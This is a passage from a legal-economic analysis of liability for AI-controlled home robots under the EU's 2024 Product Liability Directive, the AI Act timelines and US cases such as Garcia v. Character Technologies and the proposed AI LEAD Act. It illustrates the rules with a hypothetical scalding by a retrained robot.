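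The objective standard matters because, if the defence depended on what the developer actually knew, ignorance would be a complete defence and the tests would be a waste of money. Under the European Court of Justice's reading, a developer who chooses not to look for a defect cannot use the defence if accessible knowledge would have exposed it. But the standard works less well when only the developer can produce that knowledge.

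Alaimo and colleagues identify this weakness. They think the defence gives companies a clear target and encourages them to keep up when the industry is competitive or outsiders produce the safety research. But when most of the knowledge comes from one company, or a few that cooperate, they think the defence gives those companies a reason not to advance it. They also worry about new technologies that develop faster than experience of their dangers.

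Robotics has features of both situations. Universities publish adversarial tests, but they can examine open models far more thoroughly than a company's private ones, and only the company has logs from its customers' homes. A developer that published its failures would also weaken the defence for itself and its rivals. Alaimo and colleagues suggest denying the defence to a maker that was negligent in assessing or reducing development risks. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from leaving its model untested.

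#### Evidence from companies

The Rosselli Foundation, an Italian research institute, carried out the study by Alaimo and colleagues for the European Commission in 2004. They found that makers rarely used the defence in court, though confidential settlements may hide some of its influence. Only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations they contacted replied. Of the producers that answered, 47% said they made staff aware of the need to keep up with the state of the art, and 27% had a formal procedure for doing so.

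The survey also asked what companies would do if the defence disappeared:

| Reaction | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Invest more in safety research | 36% |
| Seek insurance | 32% |
| Stop or greatly reduce innovation | 24% |
| Make no significant change | 8% |

These figures are weak evidence of what companies would do, because they come from a few companies describing a hypothetical change that most of them opposed. But they suggest that the same rule could lead one maker to test more and another to leave the market.

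Finland excluded the defence for all products, yet ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation. Of the producers surveyed, 94% took no special measures when exporting to countries without the defence. These findings cast doubt on the claim that abolishing the defence would stop innovation, but they also give little reason to expect safer products. Finland is a small market, and a company that sells across Europe has little reason to redesign a product for it alone.

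The study nevertheless recommended keeping the defence, combined with compensation funds and more independent safety research. The Commission took the study into account in its 2006 report on the directive, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*. The 2024 reform kept the defence.

### The 2024 wording

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, changes the time at which the state of knowledge is assessed. To use this defence under Article 11, the manufacturer must prove that objective scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The article refers to knowledge at the time the product first went on sale or into use, or while the manufacturer still had control of it. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as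 the manufacturer can supply software updates.

Suppose a developer sells a robot in January 2027, researchers publish a new kind of failure in June 2028, and that failure causes the robot to injure someone in September 2028. Under the 1985 wording, the developer could argue that nobody knew of the danger in January 2027. Under the new wording, if the developer could still update the robot, the court can consider what the developer could have learned by September 2028. The developer might reply that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date. But the directive's preamble mentions only the period of control, which supports using the later date.

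France had tried something similar, denying the defence to a maker that learned of a defect within ten years of sale and failed to act. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that the old directive did not allow member states to add this condition. German courts already require makers to respond to dangers that emerge after a sale, whether or not anyone could have discovered them earlier, but that duty comes from negligence law.

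The change gives developers a stronger reason to follow new research and collect reports from the robots they have sold. Refusing to issue an update would not avoid the later date, because the ability to supply one is enough to keep the robot within their control. A developer could avoid it by selling a robot that it cannot update, but it could not then fix its own mistakes.

#### Countries without the full defence

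The 1985 directive let member states remove the defence, and five of the 15 members had done so at least partly by 2004:

| Country | Products without the defence |
|---|---|
| Finland | All |
| Luxembourg | All |
| Spain | Food and medicines |
| France | Products derived from the human body |
| Germany | Medicines |

Article 18 of the new directive lets member states keep these exclusions. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest, but they must notify the Commission. Finland and Luxembourg can therefore keep holding robot makers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. The narrower exclusions in Spain, France and Germany don't cover household robots, so a developer there would keep the defence unless the national legislature created a new exclusion for those robots.

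## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, applied to a home robot

A developer needs the development-risk defence only after an injured person has found someone to sue and shown that the product was defective. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes both steps easier. It replaces the 1985 directive, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for the updates they release after a sale. No court has applied it yet, so this section uses a hypothetical claim to show how it would work.

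In March 2027 a family in Munich buys a home robot on an online marketplace. A South Korean company makes the robot and a Dutch company imports it. A vision-language-action model from an American supplier controls the robot. In September 2028 the supplier retrains the model to finish kitchen tasks faster, and the robot maker sends the new version to every robot it has sold. The old version stopped pouring when a hand came near the cup. In October the family's robot pours boiling water over the hand of a visitor, a graphic designer called Lena. Her treatment, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to €80,000.

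### When the new rules start

The directive covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The text first published set the start as "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued only for products supplied before 9 December, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026. A robot sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it burns someone in 2030, unless a major modification has turned it into a new product.

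Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament was due to vote on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced in a press release that week that the bill had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

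Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its consultation on a draft law closed on 12 November, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. If Lena lived in Vienna and Austria had still not implemented the directive, she could not enforce it against the robot maker. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed, and she might have a claim against the Austrian state for her loss. The developer's share of the loss, q, could therefore differ between Munich and Vienna for a while, even for the same robot running the same software.

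### Who has to pay Lena

Lena can choose among several companies:

| Company | When Lena can sue it | How it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | If the robot was defective, even if the model was the cause | Only through the general defences |
| Model supplier | If its model made the robot defective | By proving that the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions caused the defect |
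| Importer | If the robot was defective, because the robot maker is outside the EU | Only through the general defences |
| Online marketplace | If it appeared to be the seller and nobody can identify a liable company in the EU | By naming such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of Lena's request |

If the robot maker had no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the company that stored and shipped the robot could be liable instead. A repair shop that put a different AI model into used robots and resold them would count as a manufacturer if the change was substantial.

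Every company that is liable to Lena owes her the full €80,000, though she can collect it only once. This partly solves Shavell's problem of defendants who cannot pay. If the robot maker is a start-up that goes bankrupt, the importer still owes the money, so it has a reason to ask for test results before importing the robot or to insist that the maker buy insurance, either of which would encourage precaution. But the directive does not require anyone to buy insurance, and an importer with few assets could go bankrupt too. Member states may set up funds for victims whom nobody else can pay. A fund financed by a flat levy on manufacturers would compensate Lena but would charge careful and careless companies alike.

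In Germany, Lena's health insurer would normally pay for her treatment and take over that part of her claim, as the directive allows. Like the British motor insurers, it may see the same failure many times and find that suing is worthwhile. Consumer groups can also sue on behalf of many victims where national law permits.

### Software and the open-source exception

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the 1985 directive covered downloaded software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does cover it, and the preamble gives the legislators' reasons. They list AI systems as an example of software and treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies whether the software is stored in the robot or runs in the cloud, so the American supplier could not avoid it by keeping the model on its own servers.

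The directive does not treat information or "mere source code" as a product. A model probably falls outside this exclusion, even if a supplier argues that it is only a file of numbers, because those numbers control the arm as soon as the robot runs them. The directive's definition of a component also includes intangible items.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Suppose the robot maker had used a free model from a university. Lena could not sue the university, but she could sue the robot maker over a flaw in the university's model, and the robot maker could not recover the money from anyone. The robot maker therefore has a strong reason to test a free model before using it in a kitchen. Alt's results for open-weight models suggest that such tests could prevent injuries. The directive gives the university no reason to make its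 model safer.

The open-source exemption applies only if anyone is free to use, change and redistribute the software. The exemption is lost if the supplier charges for it, or collects personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Courts will have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid cloud service is acting commercially.

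### Was the robot defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. In this consumer-expectations test, the court asks what the public at large may expect, rather than what Lena expected. Unlike California's version of the test, the European one applies to every product. Lena does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, although German courts may weigh the cost and feasibility of a safer one, as they did in the airbag case.

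A warning would do little to reduce the robot maker's liability. The European Parliament and Council explain that information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes mistakes by inattentive people and the behaviour of children. In the first section's example, the developer used a cheap warning to halve its share of losses. That probably wouldn't work in Europe, so training and physical limits are a better investment there.

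The court must also consider the effect of a robot's ability to keep learning after the sale. Suppose the September update had been harmless, but the robot had gradually stopped pausing for hands after weeks of practice in the family's kitchen. The maker could not avoid liability simply by pointing to what the robot learned there, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", according to the preamble. The maker's cheapest response may be to turn off learning in customers' homes, or to let the robot learn where the cups are but not when it is safe to pour.

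One proven failure could also help many other claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case that a German health insurer brought against Boston Scientific. The European Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof of a fault in the particular device. The legislators adopted this idea for products from the same production series, giving life-sustaining medical devices as their example. Robots running the same version of a learned policy are at least as alike as two pacemakers, but a court might apply the rule only to products from which people expect exceptional safety.

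If the robot maker restores the pause in November 2028, a court cannot find the October version defective for that reason alone. But the directive has no equivalent of the US rule on later repairs, so the court can still weigh the repair with the other evidence. A defendant may therefore have some reason to delay a repair.

### A danger that arrived with an update

A company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product first reached the market. Under the 1985 directive, this defence would have helped the robot maker, because the robot still stopped for hands in March 2027. The new directive removes the defence for software, updates and connected services within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, as it does for the development-risk defence. The result would be the same if the American supplier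 had sent the new model straight to the robots with the robot maker's consent.

This gives the robot maker a good reason to compare the old and new versions before release. The average test score could improve even if the new version lost one important behaviour, so the comparison would have to include situations the old version handled safely, such as a hand near a cup.

The maker also loses the defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The legislators mainly had in mind security holes that appear after a sale, such as one that lets an intruder switch off the robot's pause. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that leaves such a hole open will have to pay for the injuries it causes.

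Suppose the maker does send a fix and the family ignores it. The legislators say that a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update that the owner failed to install. This protects the maker most against claims over dangers that arose after the sale. If the robot was unsafe from the start, the family's neglect would probably not help the maker against Lena's claim, because under Article 13 a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes her. If the person burned was the family member who ignored the fix, a court could reduce the damages. The maker's safest course is to install safety fixes automatically, or to stop the robot from handling hot liquids until it has them.

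#### Ending support

A manufacturer could also try to limit its liability by ending support. Once it can no longer supply updates, it is not liable for dangers that arise later. It remains liable for flaws the robot already had, which will include most of the flaws in a badly trained policy. Ending support would therefore save the manufacturer little on alignment failures, and it would leave families with security holes that nobody repairs. A company that announced the end of support but kept a working update server might still be considered in control of the robot, and so remain liable for later dangers.

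### Getting the test results

Lena knows that the robot used to pause and that it stopped pausing after an update. She does not know what the supplier changed or whether anyone tested the result. Under Article 9, once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold. She could ask for:

- the robot's camera recordings and movement logs from that afternoon
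- results from tests of both versions with hands near a cup
- a description of what changed in the training data
- reports of similar incidents in other homes.

The court can make a company compile scattered records into a new document and present technical evidence in a form that Lena's lawyer can understand. But the directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law, so Lena, like Erin Ralph in Texas, may have to start an expensive case before she sees any test results.

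While the directive was being negotiated, industry associations objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and invite speculative searches through company files. The European Parliament and Council answer that courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure. Judges can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, and defendants can ask the claimant for evidence too. These limits protect a supplier's training methods from its competitors but not from Lena's expert, who may need to examine them.

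A duty to disclose evidence could, on its own, encourage a developer to keep fewer records, because it cannot hand over a log it never made. The directive's presumptions reduce this incentive by putting developers without good records at a disadvantage in court.

### When a court presumes what Lena cannot prove

Lena must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Article 10 contains five presumptions that help her:

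| What has to be shown | What the court presumes | How the defendants might answer |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect | With other proof that the robot was safe |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | By proving that the robot was still as safe as people may expect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the burn | A defect | With logs showing that Lena put her hand under the water after pouring began |
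| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause burns | The causal link | By proving that Lena knocked the cup over |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she could not prove, or both | By disputing the difficulty, or with tests of the robot's behaviour |

The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that pours water over someone's hand is harder to classify, because nothing broke and the arm carried out the movement it had learned. Lena would argue that pouring boiling water on a visitor is a malfunction whatever happened inside the robot. A court would probably accept this if her hand had been in plain view for several seconds, but might not if she had reached in at the last moment.

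The presumption for excessively difficult cases may therefore matter most. The legislators name machine learning as a source of such difficulty. Lena has to show only that a defect is likely, whereas national law often demands a high degree of probability. The change in the robot's behaviour after the update, together with a few similar reports from other homes, might be enough. She does not have to explain how the model works, or why that makes the defect hard to prove. In a 2017 vaccine case against Sanofi Pasteur, which Mondaq describes as a precursor, the European Court of Justice let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

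Manufacturers also objected that these presumptions would in effect make them prove their innocence. The legislators answered that they had chosen the lower standard while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the defendant may contest every point. For a learned policy, the presumptions may be closer to a reversal than this suggests. Once Lena has shown that a defect is likely, the maker has to prove that a system its own engineers cannot fully explain was safe. It can do this most convincingly with tests, such as running both versions on the recorded scene and on thousands of variations.

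In a hypothetical example of how this could change the maker's decision, the update would cause ten burns a year, costing €80,000 each. More testing before release would cost €200,000 and halve the number of burns.

| Effect of the law | Maker's saving from testing | Is the testing worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker pays 30% of losses, because defects are hard to prove | €120,000 | No |
| Presumptions raise its share to 60% | €240,000 | Yes |
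| Test records then cut its share of the remaining losses to 50% | €280,000 | Yes |

In the third case, the records help the maker defend itself over the five burns that still happen. A maker that expected bad results might still prefer not to test, but without results it would have little evidence to rebut a court's presumption of a defect.

### Safety rules that start later than planned

The court would also presume a defect if Lena showed that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent burns like hers. The same applies if the law requires the robot to keep logs and it lacks the equipment to do so. The timing of Europe's safety rules therefore matters for liability.

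| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the equivalent rules for machinery |

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk systems that include managing risks, keeping logs and making the system accurate and robust. These duties were due to take effect in August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed that date by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

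The omnibus also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. In principle, this means a manufacturer does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

The Machinery Regulation was due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a correction moved the date to 20 January, according to a table by IBF Solutions. It already contains some rules for machines whose behaviour evolves, including limits on their task and movement space. Lena may not be able to use these rules, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A home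 robot with Wi-Fi could well be excluded on this basis, but the same robot in a warehouse would not be.

If so, Lena would have to rely on other safety law, such as the general duty to sell only safe consumer products. Proving a breach of such a broad duty would be nearly as hard as proving a defect. The AI Act might still apply directly, through the rules on radio equipment, if the robot's AI counted as a safety component that needed outside assessment. The Act's duties for such components also start on 2 August 2028, two months before Lena's injury.

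Even then, they might not apply to her robot. The European Parliament and Council exempt systems already on the market at that date unless their design changes significantly. Once one unit has lawfully gone on sale, the maker may keep selling others of the same model under the exemption. The robot first went on sale before August 2028, so Lena would have to argue that the September retraining was a significant design change.

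This gives a developer a reason to launch before the deadline and keep later changes small. The developer might put off a major retraining that would make the robot safer, because the retrained version would have to meet every requirement. Adding a separate limit on the arm's speed or force might be less likely to count as a significant change, though that too would depend on the design.

Some manufacturers wanted further delays. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone those provisions to December 2027, arguing that companies could not manage two rounds of compliance. The omnibus did not include this postponement.

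Postponing a safety rule does not lower the safety that people may expect from a robot. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Meeting every rule is not a complete defence either, because a manufacturer avoids liability on this ground only if compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect. The delay therefore removes one of Lena's easier ways to prove her case, but she can still bring the claim.

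### Contracts between the companies

Article 15 bars any contract that limits what a company owes an injured person under the directive. The family could not sign away its own rights when it bought the robot, let alone Lena's. National laws may not limit this liability either, so a member state could not copy Florida's Senate Bill 1616 for these claims. The 1985 directive had let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany did so. Ending these caps matters for robots because one bad update can reach a whole fleet overnight.

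The companies may still split the compensation among themselves. Suppose the robot maker pays Lena, and a court decides that the model supplier was 60% responsible because it trained away the pause. The robot maker could then recover €48,000 from the supplier. The supplier, which is best placed to retrain the model, would bear part of the loss, and the robot maker would still have a reason to test the model. If their contract instead required the robot maker to bear the whole loss, the supplier would keep much of its incentive to make the model safer only if the robot maker could bargain for better training or a lower price.

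The directive expressly protects one such arrangement. A software supplier that qualifies as a small enterprise, with fewer than 50 employees and limited turnover or assets, can have the robot maker waive its right to recover the money from the supplier. The legislators wanted to support innovation by small software companies. The waiver could prevent the kind of withdrawal that Galasso and Luo found when implant patients sued DuPont, but it could also let a small company train a robot's model badly and leave the robot maker to pay. Lena could still sue the small company directly. For larger suppliers, national law decides whether such a waiver is valid.

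### How long the companies remain liable

Lena has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and the company responsible. If she had no reason to suspect the update until a newspaper reported on it in January 2030, she would have until January 2033. Her right to compensation normally ends in March 2037, ten years after the robot first reached the market, unless she has already sued. For injuries that emerge slowly, the limit is 25 years.

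A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. Continued learning can count as a substantial modification. However, a change that the manufacturer foresaw is not substantial under either the Machinery Regulation's definition or the directive's fallback definition. A maker could therefore avoid starting a new period by describing future retraining in its first risk assessment. This would encourage some planning, though a vague list of possible updates might work just as well.

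### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Suppose the water also ruined several things on the kitchen table:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's burns, including lost earnings | Yes | Personal injury and the losses that follow from it |
| Her private phone | Yes | Personal property |
| Family photographs on the phone, with no backup | Yes, if losing them costs her money | Private data |
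| A laptop she uses only for work | No | Property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| Design files that she also uses for work | No | Data used for professional purposes, even in part |
| €15,000 that a client loses because her designs are late | No | Pure economic loss, and the client is a company |
| Damage to the robot itself | No | The defective product |

Medically recognised psychological harm counts as personal injury. Breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim by themselves, so a robot maker would owe nothing under this directive if the robot merely filmed Lena and sent the recording to a stranger. She might still have a claim under data protection law, and the directive preserves claims for negligence or breach of contract. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

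A maker might try to reduce its exposure by marking a robot "for professional use only". This would help with damage to business property, but a worker burned by the robot could still claim for the injury. The label also would not defeat claims by families if the maker could foresee that they would buy the robot. It might still lower the level of safety people are entitled to expect, since the court considers the needs of the intended users. The maker would be better protected if it also refused to sell to households, and this would prevent some injuries.

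### The AI Liability Directive and the argument over reviving it

The Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. It would have covered claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, sometimes before the victim had sued. If the victim proved that a defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful behaviour.

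The proposal would have added little to Lena's claim against the robot maker, because that claim does not depend on fault. It would have helped more if a cleaning company had brought the robot into the house and carelessly disabled its safety settings, because the company would have been a user, not a manufacturer. It could also have helped victims of discrimination or financial loss, where national law compensates them. Early disclosure might have been its most useful addition for injured people, who could have seen some of the evidence before paying for a lawsuit.

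Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that on 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage, and asked for a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

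The maker of a home robot sold from 9 December will be liable for a burn much as a charger's maker would be, so Van Sparrentak's comparison already describes the law for these robots. Kokalari's argument is weaker for robots, because the AI Act does not compensate injured people and the omnibus has delayed the Act's duties for AI in products until August 2028. The gap is wider for harm to companies, which cannot claim under the new directive. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not use it to claim for a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

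## Garcia v. Character Technologies and American proposals to treat AI as a product

The EU's directive counts software as a product, so Lena could sue the American company that trained her robot's model. If the robot had scalded her in Florida, the company could have argued that it had not sold a product.

Lena's claim against the robot maker would not have this problem. A robot is a tangible object, and courts normally treat the code inside it as part of the machine, as Judge Bloom did with Autopilot. But a supplier that only licenses a model, or runs it on its own servers, may argue that it provides a service or information. If a court agrees, strict product liability does not apply to the supplier, and Lena has to prove that it was negligent. This matters most when the robot maker is a start-up with no money. The supplier's share of the loss, q, could then be close to zero even though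 the supplier chose the training data.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property" and includes other items, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a mushroom guide was not a product, although two readers needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

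### What the Garcia court decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the allegations. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other people. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted, that chatbots held sexual conversations with him, and that he believed one of them was real. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with that chatbot.

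Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had to assume the allegations were true.

The company argued that its app was a service. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, a rule that had protected the makers of a violent video game from strict liability. But she relied on *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court had held that the app was a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not the ideas in it.

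Conway made the same distinction, holding that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from the app's design. Garcia objected to what the chatbots wrote, but also to design choices such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

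#### Google as a parts supplier

Conway's ruling on Google matters most to a company that supplies models for robots. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped integrate the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

Google denied supplying any component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the chatbot's design and provided computing tailored to Character Technologies' needs, and Conway found these allegations sufficient. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. She contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker but had not taken a substantial part in fitting them into the car.

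This could discourage a model supplier from helping a robot maker test the model in real kitchens, because that help might count as taking part. Staying away would protect a supplier whose model was sound but unsuitable for that robot, but not one whose model was itself defective.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, partly because its own employees had researched the dangers of its models. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that Conway could not consider what either company had done since to correct the problems, and that such evidence might have changed the result later. A supplier that finds a hazard therefore has good reason to fix it and record the fix, but suppliers may also be reluctant to look for hazards because their research can be used against them.

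The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Garcia alleged that they had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal that left behind a "shell". Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence on the point. If courts were willing to look behind companies in this way, putting a risky robot business in a subsidiary without money would give the parent company less protection from liability.

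#### How the case ended

Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the terms as largely undisclosed. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

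Character.AI changed its app both before and after Garcia sued. Its app-store rating was for ages 12 and up until August 2024, about two months before the suit. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it faced several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so nobody can attribute that decision to Conway's ruling alone. The decision also restricted who could use the product, which is easier than introducing a better-behaved model.

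### The argument in 2026

Developers continued to argue that chatbots are not products. In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose, California, to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The court had assigned the case, which concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, to Judge Virginia DeMarchi, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Three months before the *Garcia* ruling, she had dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok. The law firm Dechert reports that she found the alleged product and defect unclear and held that product liability did not cover how the platforms moderated content.

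OpenAI made a similar argument when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). But according to one of the complaints, OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as a product. Twelve more ChatGPT cases are proceeding together in San Francisco.

Developers can also be sued for defamation. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Because defamation law applies to speech, a developer that persuades a court to treat its model's output as speech could still be liable for some of that output.

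### From a chatbot to a robot's model

Lena's case is easier than Garcia's in one respect: pouring water over her hand communicates no idea, so the free-speech defence hardly applies. A model that steers an arm is also much closer to a compass than to a mushroom guide, because nobody reads its output and decides whether to believe it.

That reasoning should hold even when the output is text. In some robots, one company's model plans in words and another company's software moves the arm. If the model outputs "pour the water now", the arm moves without any person considering the sentence first. The model's supplier could argue that it provided only information, but that argument would be stronger if the model were instead advising a nurse how to lift a patient.

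*Garcia* helps Lena less in another respect. Most of the design faults Conway listed were in the finished app, such as missing age checks. On a robot, the equivalent features would be force limits and emergency stops, which the robot maker usually controls, while the supplier provides the learned policy. Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, but she did not hold that a model supplied separately is always a product. Her ruling also does not bind other courts.

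### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that would settle the question for the whole country. The main provisions of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, are:

| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Treat AI systems as products |
| Developers | Make them liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and defective products that are unreasonably dangerous |
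| Deployers, who use or operate a system | Make them liable as developers if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it and cause harm |
| Contracts | Bar terms that waive rights, dictate where or how people can sue, or "unreasonably" limit liability |
| Lawsuits | Let injured people, states and the US attorney general sue in federal court, generally within four years of discovering the harm and its cause |
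| State law | Override it only where it conflicts, and allow stronger protections |
| Foreign developers | Require an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary says a covered system may be part of other hardware, so a robot's AI model would count as one.

Under the bill, a claimant who alleges a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to the claim for careless design, but it separately makes developers strictly liable for defective products even if they took "all possible care". Courts would have to decide whether a claimant who relies only on strict liability must also prove an alternative. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a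 claimant who cannot explain why a robot acted as it did.

Under the bill, breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but complying would not be a complete defence. A claimant who alleges inadequate warnings must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A developer need not warn about obvious dangers, though the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to a child.

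#### Who pays when the developer cannot

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. This gives a hospital or warehouse a reason to check a robot company's finances and insurance before buying. But people who operate a system for personal use also count as deployers. A family whose robot came from a bankrupt start-up might therefore owe a visitor it scalded everything the start-up would have owed. The family could seek repayment from the start-up but would recover almost nothing.

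If the developer can pay, a court must dismiss the claim against a deployer that did nothing wrong. The ban on unfair contract terms would then stop a model supplier from using its licence to block an injured person's claim. It is less clear whether a supplier could make a robot maker promise to reimburse it for damages, since a court might not consider that an unreasonable limit on liability.

A supplier could also specify a narrow intended use for its model, such as in warehouses without visitors. That would help it blame a robot maker that knowingly put the model in homes. But the supplier would still be liable for misuse it could reasonably foresee, as with a "professional use only" label in Europe.

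The bill would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, including suits over injuries that happened before then. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, says this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Covering past injuries would also do little for safety, because retraining a model cannot prevent an injury that has already happened.

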